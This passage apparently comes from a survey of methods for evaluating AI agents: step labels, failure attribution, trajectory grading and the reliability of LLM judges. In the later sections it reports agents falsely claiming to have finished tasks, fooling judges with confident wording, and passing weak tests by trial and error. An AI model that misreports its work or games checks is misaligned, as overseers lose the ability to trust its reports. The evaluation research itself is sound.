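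If a step has no target or its target isn't feasible, the remaining labels are automatically "no". In the presentation example, clicking "New Slide" targets the second subgoal and completes it if the slide appears in the right place. Checking afterwards that the slide is there normally doesn't count as further progress.

Twenty-five annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours producing 67,264 labels. A reviewer labelled each run without seeing the annotator's work, then compared the two sets of labels. If the two sets differed on more than 5% of steps, the annotator had to revise the work. Agreement was very high, with Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1) between 0.85 and 0.99 for the four labels.

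To grade new agents without this labour, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol as a judge. They measured its accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels, so a judge can't do well just by always choosing the commoner answer. The scores below are out of 100:

| Label | Second human | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progressed | 94.1 | 74.7 |
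| Completed | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising completed subgoals but much worse at judging feasibility and progress. It marked only 5.1% of steps as infeasible, compared with 15.3% for the human annotators. Some of these decisions are hard for people too. If an agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably count that as progress or not.

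Wang and colleagues then tested 14 models. These five show how much can differ behind a success rate:

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps spent on each infeasible subgoal attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
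| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 complete almost the same share of tasks, but Sonnet 5 spends about four times as long on subgoals it cannot achieve. GPT-5.6-Sol completes a larger share of subgoals than Opus 4.8 but fewer whole tasks, which suggests that its failed runs often get closer to the end. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions, which a check of the final files would have missed.

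The labels can also help developers decide what to fix. Only 39% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. In one case, Minimax M3 repeatedly tried to close a window but missed the button. A developer who saw only the failed task might have blamed the model's planning.

The completion figures are more trustworthy than the click figures, because the judge is much more accurate on completion than on progress. The order of the top models is uncertain because Wang and colleagues ran each model once on each of 305 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points for a score near 77%. Step counts can also mislead, since one step can contain several mouse and keyboard actions.

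### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers often want to know which step made a run fail. Researchers call identifying that step failure localisation or failure attribution. The step may come well before the first visible problem. For example, the airline agent went wrong several calls before it reported cancelling the wrong Rome flight.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run after someone corrects the mistake at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if

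$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is the target.

Which mistake counts as decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes the first mistake in any failed run decisive, because everything after it goes right. If an agent misformatted a date, fixed it at once, and later opened the wrong booking, the date error would count as decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the rest of the run unfold after the correction. With the date corrected, the agent would probably still open the wrong booking, so the run would still fail.

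In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one part of a system invents a fact and another part is supposed to check it, they blame the checker for letting it through. Suppose the airline agent had to read the flight details back to the customer before cancelling, but didn't. Chen and colleagues would blame the missed confirmation, whereas Zhang and colleagues would blame the call that opened the wrong booking. Both answers could help a developer, but they lead to different fixes.

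Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations before discussing them. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to identify the agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake.

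Reading everything at once identified the agent most accurately, at 53.5%, while reading step by step was best for finding the exact step but reached only 14.2%. Random guessing would average about 11.6% on steps, because many of the logs have ten steps or fewer. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero. Agent and step accuracy differ partly because of how they are defined. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent can act many times, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step.

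Part of the difficulty was missing information. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably find the cause of the failure from these logs. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the inputs, tool records and system settings included. Given the correct answer to the original task, the judge found the decisive step in 30.3% of these runs, compared with about 17% when the researchers removed the extra information from the logs. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised its accuracy to 33.3%. Human annotators also disagreed at first about the decisive step, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

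TRAIL sets a related task in which the judge has to list the errors in a run, with the location and type of each, rather than find one cause. The runs come from GAIA and SWE-bench, and some are too long to fit in a model's context window. The best model that Deshpande and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and type right for 18% of errors on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench.

Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, have since reported that 62% and 64% of the errors their system flagged matched a human label. The system used GPT-5.4 to assess each model or tool call separately, with some context from neighbouring calls, and added checks on the whole run. When the same model read each complete record in one go, the figures were 15% and 1%. These percentages don't measure how many errors the system missed. The comparison is still strong evidence that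 dividing up a long record helps, although doing so multiplies the number of calls to the judge.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got good results on completion from a judge that read a whole run at once. Their judge had to answer the same short list of questions about every step, whereas a TRAIL judge has to search the full record for errors of many kinds. A fixed set of questions may keep the judge from skipping parts of a long run.

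A system can correctly list five errors without knowing which of them mattered, so the high TRAIL scores don't mean that finding the cause of a failure is nearly solved. A failure may also have more than one plausible cause. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that newer datasets have begun to allow for this and for disagreement between experts. They also describe DoVer, which tests a suspected cause by changing that part of the run and replaying it to see whether the result improves. For the airline agent, this would mean restoring the database to its state before the agent opened the wrong booking, supplying the right reference, and letting the agent continue.

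## Grading the whole trajectory

Trajectory evaluation grades all the steps in a run together, rather than grading each step and adding up the results. Suppose the airline agent never verifies the customer's identity but makes the other four calls correctly. A grader that looks at each call separately can give all four full marks, because there is no verification call to grade. Averaging step scores also hides how serious a fault was. One bad step in 20 lowers the average by 5%, whether the agent made a formatting error or cancelled the wrong customer's flight.

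A grader that reads the whole run can check for omissions, calls in the wrong order, needless repetition and effort out of proportion to the task. It can also fail the entire run because of a single event. Yehudai and colleagues criticise τ-bench's end-to-end scores for overlooking policy violations and errors in the flow of the conversation.

Trajectory scores can still be sums, but the parts are criteria and not steps. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a method for coding agents, scores a completed run $\tau$ as

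$$s(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, q_k(\tau)$$

where $q_k$ is how well the whole run meets criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. This can separate two failed runs if one of them got closer to the faulty code.

### Comparing a run with a reference

The simplest trajectory graders compare the agent's calls with a reference trajectory. Four of the comparisons give a pass or a fail:

- **Exact match:** the agent made the same calls in the same order, with nothing added.
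- **In-order match:** the reference calls all appear in the right order, but the agent may have made other calls in between.
- **Any-order match:** the reference calls all appear somewhere in the run. (Stricter versions also reject extra calls.)
- **Subset match:** the agent used no tool from outside the reference, though it may have left some out.

Others give a degree of similarity. Precision is the share of the agent's tools that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference tools that the agent used. F1 combines them:

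$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

ICLR Blogposts lists two F1 scores that treat the run as a graph. Node F1 compares the tools, while edge F1 is sensitive to order because it compares the links between consecutive calls. Edit distance, usually Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence normalises it.

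The airline's reference trajectory is verify identity, get booking, check policy, cancel, refund. Suppose the agent's run is get booking, verify identity, check policy, check policy, cancel, refund. The agent opened the booking before verifying identity and read the policy twice.

Exact and in-order matching both give 0, but any-order matching gives 1 because all five calls are there, so it passes a run that broke the identity rule. Node F1 is also 1, since the agent used the same five tools. The reference has four links and the run has five, but they share only two, from policy to cancel and from cancel to refund, so edge precision is 2/5, recall is 2/4 and edge F1 is 0.44.

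The Levenshtein distance is 2, but the two edits don't correspond one-to-one to the agent's two faults. The shortest repair deletes the early booking lookup and changes the first policy check into a booking lookup. Edit distance measures how different two sequences are, and the edits need not correspond to anything the agent did wrong.

Two other runs show how misleading similarity to the reference can be. In one, the agent verifies the customer's identity, then harmlessly lists all their bookings before opening the right one. In the other, the agent follows the reference except that it never verifies the customer's identity.

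| Measure | Identity checked late, policy read twice | Bookings listed first | Identity never checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subset match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Node F1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Edge F1 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Levenshtein distance | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The run with no identity check has the highest edge F1 of the three, so no pass mark could accept the harmless run and reject the one that skipped verification. In-order matching grades all three correctly, but only because the airline's five calls have to be made in a fixed order.

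All these measures also miss errors in a tool call's arguments if they compare only tool names, so an agent that cancelled the wrong booking could match the reference perfectly.

### When several paths are good

The main objection to reference trajectories is that most tasks have more than one good path. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple, points out that an agent may use different tools, use the same tools in another order, or finish the task by trial and error. Listing every path quickly becomes impractical. Ten calls that don't depend on one another have $10!$, or about 3.6 million, possible orders, even with no alternative tools.

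This is a strong objection to exact matching, but a grader doesn't need a list of whole paths. It can use a partial order, which specifies only which calls must come before others. The airline might require the identity check before any call that opens a booking, and the policy check before the cancellation. The agent could then list bookings or reread the policy without losing marks.

In *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), people identify which tools depend on which, and a program generates every valid path, meaning every order of tool calls that respects those dependencies. One example with four tools has only five such paths. As the agent acts, the grader discards the paths that no longer match its actions. The method suits small tasks with a known set of tools, but it can't recognise a solution that uses a tool outside that set.

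Milestones are looser still. A milestone is something that must happen during the run, however the agent brings it about. One ToolSandbox task asks the agent to text a friend while the phone's mobile service is off. It has four milestones:

1. The phone's settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent looks up the friend's number, before or after step 1.
3. After both of these, the agent calls the tool that sends messages.
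4. The message database contains a text to the right number with roughly the right content.

The grader matches milestones to moments in the run in whatever permitted order gives the highest average similarity, from 0 to 1. ToolSandbox also has "minefields", events that must not happen. If $S_+$ is the milestone score and $S_-$ the minefield score, the final score is

$$S = S_+ \times \mathbf{1}[S_- = 0]$$

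so touching a minefield reduces the whole score to 0. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for impossible tasks, where an agent should notice that it lacks a tool instead of inventing the missing information.

The forbidden events can determine whether a run passes. If each of the five airline calls is a milestone, in the reference order, the run with the late identity check can still match four of them in order and score 0.8. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a ToolSandbox scenario as a success if its score exceeds 0.55. By that standard, the airline run would succeed unless the test's author had also made opening a booking for an unverified customer a minefield.

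Other benchmarks use milestones to give partial credit. TheAgentCompany, which sets long office tasks in coding, management and finance, gives credit for completed subtasks. WebCanvas measures how often web agents reach "key nodes" in a workflow. Like the subgoals in OSWorld-Pro, these measures distinguish agents that nearly succeed from those that fail immediately. But partial credit can reward the wrong thing. If the airline agent cancels the flight but never issues the refund, it reaches four of five milestones and scores 80%. The customer would be better off with an agent that did nothing and scored 0%, because they would still have a flight.

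Evaluators can build the reference from successful runs instead of writing rules. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified. It merges at least five passing runs of a task into a graph in which equivalent actions share a node and different strategies form branches, then scores each run against a graph made from other runs. Of its 60 tasks, 47 had enough passing runs. The graph can recognise several approaches, but an approach that none of the merged runs used will still look unusual. In a test on one task, the choice of which runs to merge explained 64% of the variation in scores.

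### TRACE

Reference-free methods assess the run without any correct path to compare it with. The simplest is to give an LLM judge the transcript and ask for a score. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, propose a more structured method called TRACE, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. (*TRACE* (2026) is an unrelated method for research agents with the same name.)

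TRACE builds an "evidence bank" as it goes through the run. After each step it adds an entry with the tool, the input and the result. An LLM evaluator then uses the bank to judge three things:

1. **Hallucination.** Before each action, the agent writes down a thought. The evaluator checks whether that thought follows from the evidence collected so far. The hallucination score is the share of steps that fail. Facts that the model knows from training count as hallucinations, even if they are true, because the aim is to test whether the agent relies on its tools.
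2. **Efficiency.** If the final answer is correct, the evaluator picks out the smallest set of entries needed to reach it. Efficiency is the size of that set divided by the size of the whole bank.
3. **Adaptivity.** When a tool fails, the evaluator checks whether the agent's next step acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative.

TRACE's efficiency score depends on which entries the answer needed, not on their order, so it can handle multiple paths but is a poor test of the airline's rules. The faulty run has six entries in its evidence bank, one of them a repeated policy check, so its efficiency is 5/6, or 0.83. It would get the same score if it had verified identity on time. An evaluator that took the instructions literally might discard the identity check too, since the final message doesn't depend on it, and lower the score to 0.67. The other two dimensions wouldn't detect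 the breach either, unless the agent wrongly stated that it had already verified the customer. Kim and colleagues designed TRACE for tasks that end in an answer, where this limitation matters less.

The TRACE paper builds its test data from correct runs in two existing benchmarks, GTA and m&m's, which GPT-4o rearranged into other valid orders. It then adds unnecessary calls, unsupported thoughts and reactions to broken tools, labelling each insertion, to produce datasets of 761 and 735 runs. An item was included only if three language models all judged it valid, and a person who checked samples of their verdicts agreed with nearly 99% of them.

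On the GTA runs, TRACE with Claude Sonnet 4 classified 94.6% of steps correctly for efficiency, compared with 86.1% when the same model read the transcript without an evidence bank. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved from 55.7% to 70.5%. Gains on hallucination and adaptivity were mostly smaller. On the m&m's runs, which contain no written thoughts, the evidence bank made almost no difference to the stronger models.

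These results show that TRACE can find flaws that a language model planted in otherwise clean runs. Natural mistakes may be harder to spot because the rest of the run isn't clean.

Kim and colleagues also used TRACE to compare nine models on GTA. GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen-72B had almost the same overall accuracy (52.8%, 52.6% and 52.0%), but o3-mini was noticeably worse at coping with broken tools. Its adaptivity score was 0.63, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.80 for Qwen-72B. This comparison rests on little data, though. Every evaluator's adaptivity score for o3-mini is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests it encountered only about 22 broken tools.

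### TRAJECT-Bench

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, take the opposite approach and control the tasks so that reference paths work. Their benchmark has 1,228 working tools from ten areas such as travel, finance and music, and 5,670 queries, most of which need three to ten tools. They removed tools that did the same job as another, so that each query would have one clearly correct set of calls. This deals with the problem of multiple paths, but it also makes the toolset tidier than a real one.

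Some queries need a chain of tools, each using an earlier result. Others need "parallel" calls that don't depend on each other, and for these the reference is an unordered set. Each parallel query also has a simple version that states what is needed and a hard version that only implies it, for example by asking for "hotels with good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score.

The main path measures are exact match on the names of the tools, the proportion of the required tools included, and whether the arguments are correct. An LLM judge checks the final answer separately. With only the tools from the right area to choose from, three of the ten models scored as follows on parallel queries:

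| Model | Exact match, simple | Correct answer, simple | Exact match, hard | Correct answer, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 | 84.6% | 90.5% | 44.5% | 51.7% |
| Kimi-k2 | 81.5% | 90.2% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| GPT5-mini | 81.7% | 83.4% | 15.5% | 38.0% |

The path measures help explain the drop on hard queries. Claude-3.7, for instance, matched the full set of tools only 13.5% of the time but included 55.4% of the required tools on average, so it often found part of the solution. Across models, the exact-match rate fell most steeply as the number of required tools rose from three to five.

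GPT5-mini's results on hard queries also show how much a reference can leave out. The model answered correctly 38% of the time but matched the reference only 15.5% of the time, so at least 22% of its runs reached a correct answer by a path that didn't match. Exact match can't show whether the model found good alternatives in those runs, despite the tidy toolset, or answered from memory. He and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models can answer from memory even after calling the wrong tools.

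Most of these scores also reflect the tool calls a model plans more than those it makes while carrying out a task. According to *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), TRAJECT-Bench mainly asks a model to predict the calls in one go, with descriptions of all the tools in its prompt. When He and colleagues let Claude-3.7 act and search for tools over several turns, its exact-match score on hard queries rose from 13.5% to 29.6%.

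### EvoProbe

EvoProbe, by Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), scores both outcomes and paths on cybersecurity challenges, in which an agent must break into a system or solve a puzzle to find a hidden string. Eight models wrote the tasks, attempted them and judged the attempts. After checks by agents and people, 66 tasks remained, 48 of them in the first round.

Each model attempted each task three times. Its outcome score is the average over those attempts, with credit for completed subtasks. For the path score, the judges read only one attempt, normally the best. They award up to 20 points on each of five dimensions: combining information, reasoning, using tools, choosing a reasonable path, and recovering from errors. Judges that did better on a task get more weight when grading it. With eight judges and no ties, the best solver's scores count for 22% of the path score and the worst solver's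 for 3%.

In the first round, the models did worst on choosing a path (12.5 out of 20 on average) and recovering from errors (13.0). In the subtask scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6-Terra both earned 91.7% of the points for initial reconnaissance, but Sonnet earned only 27% of the points for exploiting the weakness, while Terra earned 77%.

Guo and colleagues gave such findings to the three models that had written the hardest tasks and asked them to write new ones. All eight models scored lower on the 18 new tasks than on the 18 that the same three models had written earlier, and the average outcome score fell from 4.07 to 3.59 out of 10. It is hard to say how much the findings contributed to the drop, because there was no comparison set of new tasks written without them.

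### How often paths and outcomes disagree

If path scores always ranked agents in the same order as outcome scores, developers choosing between agents could skip them. One way to check is to take every pair of models in a study and see whether the two scores disagree about which is better:

| Study | Path score | Outcome score | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAJECT-Bench, simple parallel | Exact match | Correct answer | 5 of 45 |
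| TRAJECT-Bench, hard parallel | Exact match | Correct answer | 3 of 45 |
| TRAJECT-Bench, sequential | Exact match | Correct answer | 9 of 45 |
| EvoProbe, first round | Judges' path score | Average task score | 2 of 28 |
| AgentLens | Quality of passing runs | Share of runs that pass | 13 of 28 |

In TRAJECT-Bench and EvoProbe, the rankings mostly agree, and many of the reversals involve models with nearly equal scores. Kimi-k2 is a clearer exception, ranking third for correct answers but seventh for exact match on simple parallel queries.

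The quality ranking in AgentLens differs far more from the pass-rate ranking, partly because it compares only successful runs, so a model gets no credit for succeeding often. GPT-4o came last on pass rate but third on quality. Sahoo and colleagues found the same quality ranking on the 22 tasks that every model had solved, so GPT-4o's higher place doesn't seem to come from solving easier tasks.

Disagreement alone doesn't make a path score useful, since a random score would disagree even more. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether path scores give developers any new information. The agents wrote software tests for known bugs. A developer could see whether a test ran and failed on the faulty code, and how much the run had cost, but not whether the test would pass once someone fixed the bug or keep failing after an unrelated change.

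Yan and colleagues found that a statistical model could predict the hidden result from visible status and cost alone with an AUC of 0.826. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good test ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding a path score from their largest judge raised it to 0.876, while four smaller judges gave no improvement distinguishable from zero. Simple measures, such as how many files the agent read and whether it ran its own test, captured most of the predictive information in the large judge's score. They also tried three published path metrics. Two helped, but TRACE's combined score did not (a change of −0.006). TRACE may still be useful for finding waste or unsupported claims, which is closer to its purpose.

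Path scores helped most where the visible result was least informative. Among the 722 tests that ran and failed as they should, 42% of those with above-median path scores passed the hidden check, compared with 17% of the rest.

### Whether an odd but successful path should lose marks

The argument for taking marks off a successful run is that a good result can hide a bad method. Sahoo and colleagues classed 10.7% of passing runs as "Lucky Passes", based on signs such as repeated blind attempts or missing tests. In about a third of these, the agent had fixed only part of the problem and the benchmark's tests missed the rest. In another third, the agent tried one thing after another until something worked. Such trial and error may be fine in a sandbox but dangerous where an action is irreversible or each attempt costs money. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes a run that earned a perfect task score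 after a long detour through irrelevant searches. *GroundEval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that giving credit only for a correct final answer can reward incorrect reasoning.

The opposing argument is that an "odd" run is often just one the evaluator didn't think of. Sahoo and colleagues themselves put 15 of their 122 Lucky Passes, about one in eight, in a category called "Divergent-but-Valid", for runs that took a legitimate alternative approach. Efficiency scores, like progress scores for single steps, can also penalize agents for being careful. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1 had already found the name of a café but made another call to confirm it, and its efficiency score fell below that of a model that didn't check. If developers train agents on such scores, the agents may learn to imitate familiar solutions and stop checking their work.

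A grader can check directly whether the path broke a rule, took an unnecessary risk, wasted a meaningful amount of time or money, or reached an answer without support. These are better reasons to deduct marks than unfamiliarity. Listing all the customer's bookings departs from the airline's reference path but does none of these things. Opening a booking before verifying the customer's identity breaks a rule, even if the refund arrives. Rule-breaking is worth scoring separately, as dedicated policy scores do, because otherwise an agent can make up for a privacy breach by being quick.

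How much to penalize extra steps depends on the use. A second policy check costs the airline almost nothing in one conversation, but the cost may add up over a million. Reporting the number of steps beside the success rate lets the airline decide how much the extra steps matter. ToolSandbox does this by leaving efficiency out of its milestone score and counting turns separately.

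## How reliable language models are as graders of agent runs

Many of the step and trajectory scores described so far, including TRACE's, come from an LLM judge. In published tests, these judges range from barely better than guessing to almost as good as an expert. Much of the difference comes from what information the judge was given and what it had to decide.

### Setting up a judge

An LLM judge's prompt normally contains the task, some or all of the transcript, a rubric (written grading criteria) and the format for the verdict. The airline's judge would also need the refund policy, because without it the judge would have no basis for requiring the identity check before the agent opens a booking.

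*ClawTrack* publishes its judge's prompt. The judge gets the task, the conversation up to the turn it is grading, and a rubric for each of four qualities: pursuing the right goal, working efficiently, using information, and checking results. The rubrics are specific to each task. In a task that involves reconciling sales records, an agent earns top marks for efficiency if it reads all three files at once, and very low marks if it takes ten turns to do work that needs three or four. The judge returns four numerical scores in a machine-readable format. The prompt also includes an instruction not to let one overall impression determine all four scores.

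### Measuring agreement with people

To test a judge, researchers usually ask people to grade the same runs and compare the verdicts. The simplest measure is the percentage of runs on which they agree, but this is misleading when most runs fail. Suppose experts grade 100 airline runs and pass only 10. One judge fails every run without reading it, and another makes a reasonable attempt:

| | Fails everything | Reads the runs |
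|---|---|---|
| Good runs it passes | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Bad runs it fails | 90 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.43 |

The useless judge has the higher agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement the judge would get by assigning the same number of passes and fails at random. For the second judge, $p_e$ is $0.10 \times 0.14 + 0.90 \times 0.86$, or about 0.79, so an agreement of 0.88 is only a moderate improvement on chance. If the experts and the judge had each passed half the runs, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

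Researchers report precision and recall to tell whether a judge is too generous or too strict, which kappa doesn't show. Precision is the share of the runs the judge passed that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that it passed.

### Generous judges and strict rules

*AgentRewardBench* compares 12 LLM judges with experts on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had actually failed.

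The benchmarks' own rule-based graders erred in the opposite direction, with 83.8% precision but passing only 55.9% of successful runs. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejects the same answer in a full sentence.

Both kinds of error can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. But Qwen scored higher than GPT-4o under both the rules (29.5% to 25.6%) and a GPT-4o judge (52.6% to 50.0%).

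Judges were especially poor at spotting side effects. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini flagged a run for unnecessary actions that could cause harm, the experts agreed about 7% of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones do much better on some questions. For example, OSWorld-Pro's judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising completed subgoals.

### Planting faults in correct runs

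Expert labels are expensive, so some researchers take a correct run, damage it in a known way and see whether the judge notices. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes nine kinds of damage. The examples here apply them to the airline agent:

| Damage | Example |
|---|---|
| Change an argument | The refund is for the wrong amount |
| Swap a tool | The agent calls "refund" where it should call "cancel" |
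| Insert an invented tool | The agent calls a "waive fee" tool that doesn't exist |
| Remove a required argument | The cancel call has no booking reference |
| Add a meaningless argument | The cancel call includes a made-up field |
| Drop a step | The identity check is missing |
| Corrupt a result | The policy tool returns a garbled fare rule |
| Stop halfway | The run ends before the cancellation |
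| Repeat steps | The agent checks the policy three times |

The judge compares the damaged run with the original, in both orders. If it prefers the run with repeated steps, it is biased towards length. KC also warns of judges that overlook invented tools or wrong arguments. The paper tested only one judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only on text answers, so its results don't show how common these problems are with agent runs. The judge preferred a padded answer 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi, but each figure is based on just ten original answers.

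Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, does measure detection in agent runs. (This is a different Mohammadi from the lead author of the 2025 survey.) The setting is a simulated refund desk much like the airline's, with 100 correct runs and 300 that each contain one planted fault. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. That looks like partial success, but it flagged the correct originals exactly as often. A fairer measure is the difference between the two rates:

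$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{its correct original})$$

The judge that read only the reply had a $\Delta$ of 0 on these faults. When the same model read the whole run and had to check each step, it flagged all 200 runs with these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. A smaller Llama model with the same instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it couldn't distinguish correct runs from faulty ones. Its F1 was still fairly high, at 0.85, because most of the runs were faulty.

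The successful judge still often missed invented claims or promises. In some runs the agent did everything correctly and then added one to its reply, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that no tool had mentioned. Mohammadi used four such sentences. The judge caught one of them every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

As with TRACE's tests, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. When a model ran the refund desk itself, 13 of its 60 runs went wrong, all because it stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of those 13, but 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted.

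Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same approach with agents that look up medical records and order drugs or tests. Six judges graded 416 faulty runs and their correct originals. These are the average results when the judges had to check each step:

| What the judge read | $\Delta$, fault didn't change the answer | $\Delta$, fault changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
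|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the records returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing the judge what the tools returned produced the biggest overall improvement. Adding the agent's own reasoning made judges worse at detecting when the agent misreported a value from the records. Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found that nine acknowledged the mismatch despite the verdict. Specialist training didn't help. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, was the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses, and it missed four out of nine.

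### When the agent falsely reports success

A judge that relies on the agent's account will pass an airline agent that announces a refund it never made. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that in 45% of failed airline runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the agent claimed to have done something that the database didn't show.

Advani asked five judges to separate these false successes from real ones, using five different prompts. The best AUC was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise it above that. Confident closing language made judges more likely to say the agent had finished, whether or not it had. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls, their best AUC was 0.54, and they tended to treat longer lists as a sign of success. This is more direct evidence of length bias in agent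 grading than the evidence in *BabelJudge*.

A simple classifier based on words and word pairs did much better, with an AUC of 0.83 on unseen tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, since only the classifier had learned from labelled runs. Advani's labels for τ²-bench also depend partly on the wording of the agent's last message. But a similar classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 on AppWorld, where the labels don't depend on wording at all.

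Agents can also mislead judges in the middle of a run. In one case from *AgentRewardBench*, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

### Judges that can look for themselves

A judge that reads only the transcript can't check whether a refund was issued. An agent-as-a-judge has tools, so it could check by querying the airline's database. It could also open the files or run the code that the graded agent produced.

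Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, introduced the idea of using an agent to judge other agents and tested it on three coding agents. They wrote 55 software tasks with 365 requirements, and three experts decided which requirements each agent had met. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the decisions before they debated and reached a consensus. The agent judge matched that consensus about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary LLM judge.

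These are raw agreement figures. Because the coding agents failed most of the requirements, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts 79% of the time if a requirement counts as met only when its prerequisites are also met, and 63% of the time if prerequisites are ignored. The agent judge beats both figures, but the ordinary judge may have been no better than one that rejected everything.

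*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agent judges more widely, with 516 runs on 155 tasks in three areas: web research, files and databases, and office software. In web research, the judge can search for evidence itself. In the other two areas, the benchmark replays the agent's actions to recreate the state it left behind, which the judge can then explore with tools.

Giving the judge access to tools raised its F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The benefit varied widely by task, with GPT-5-mini gaining 31 points on presentations but only 2 on databases. Letting the judge take more turns also helped, but telling it to reason harder didn't consistently help.

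The choice of model mattered about as much as the tools. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools. For comparison, a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 67 on a set with equal numbers of good and bad runs. The file and database runs are roughly balanced, and most judges without tools scored below 67 on the file tasks. Agent judges clearly do better, but they still make many mistakes.

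### Why ClawTrack's judge did so well

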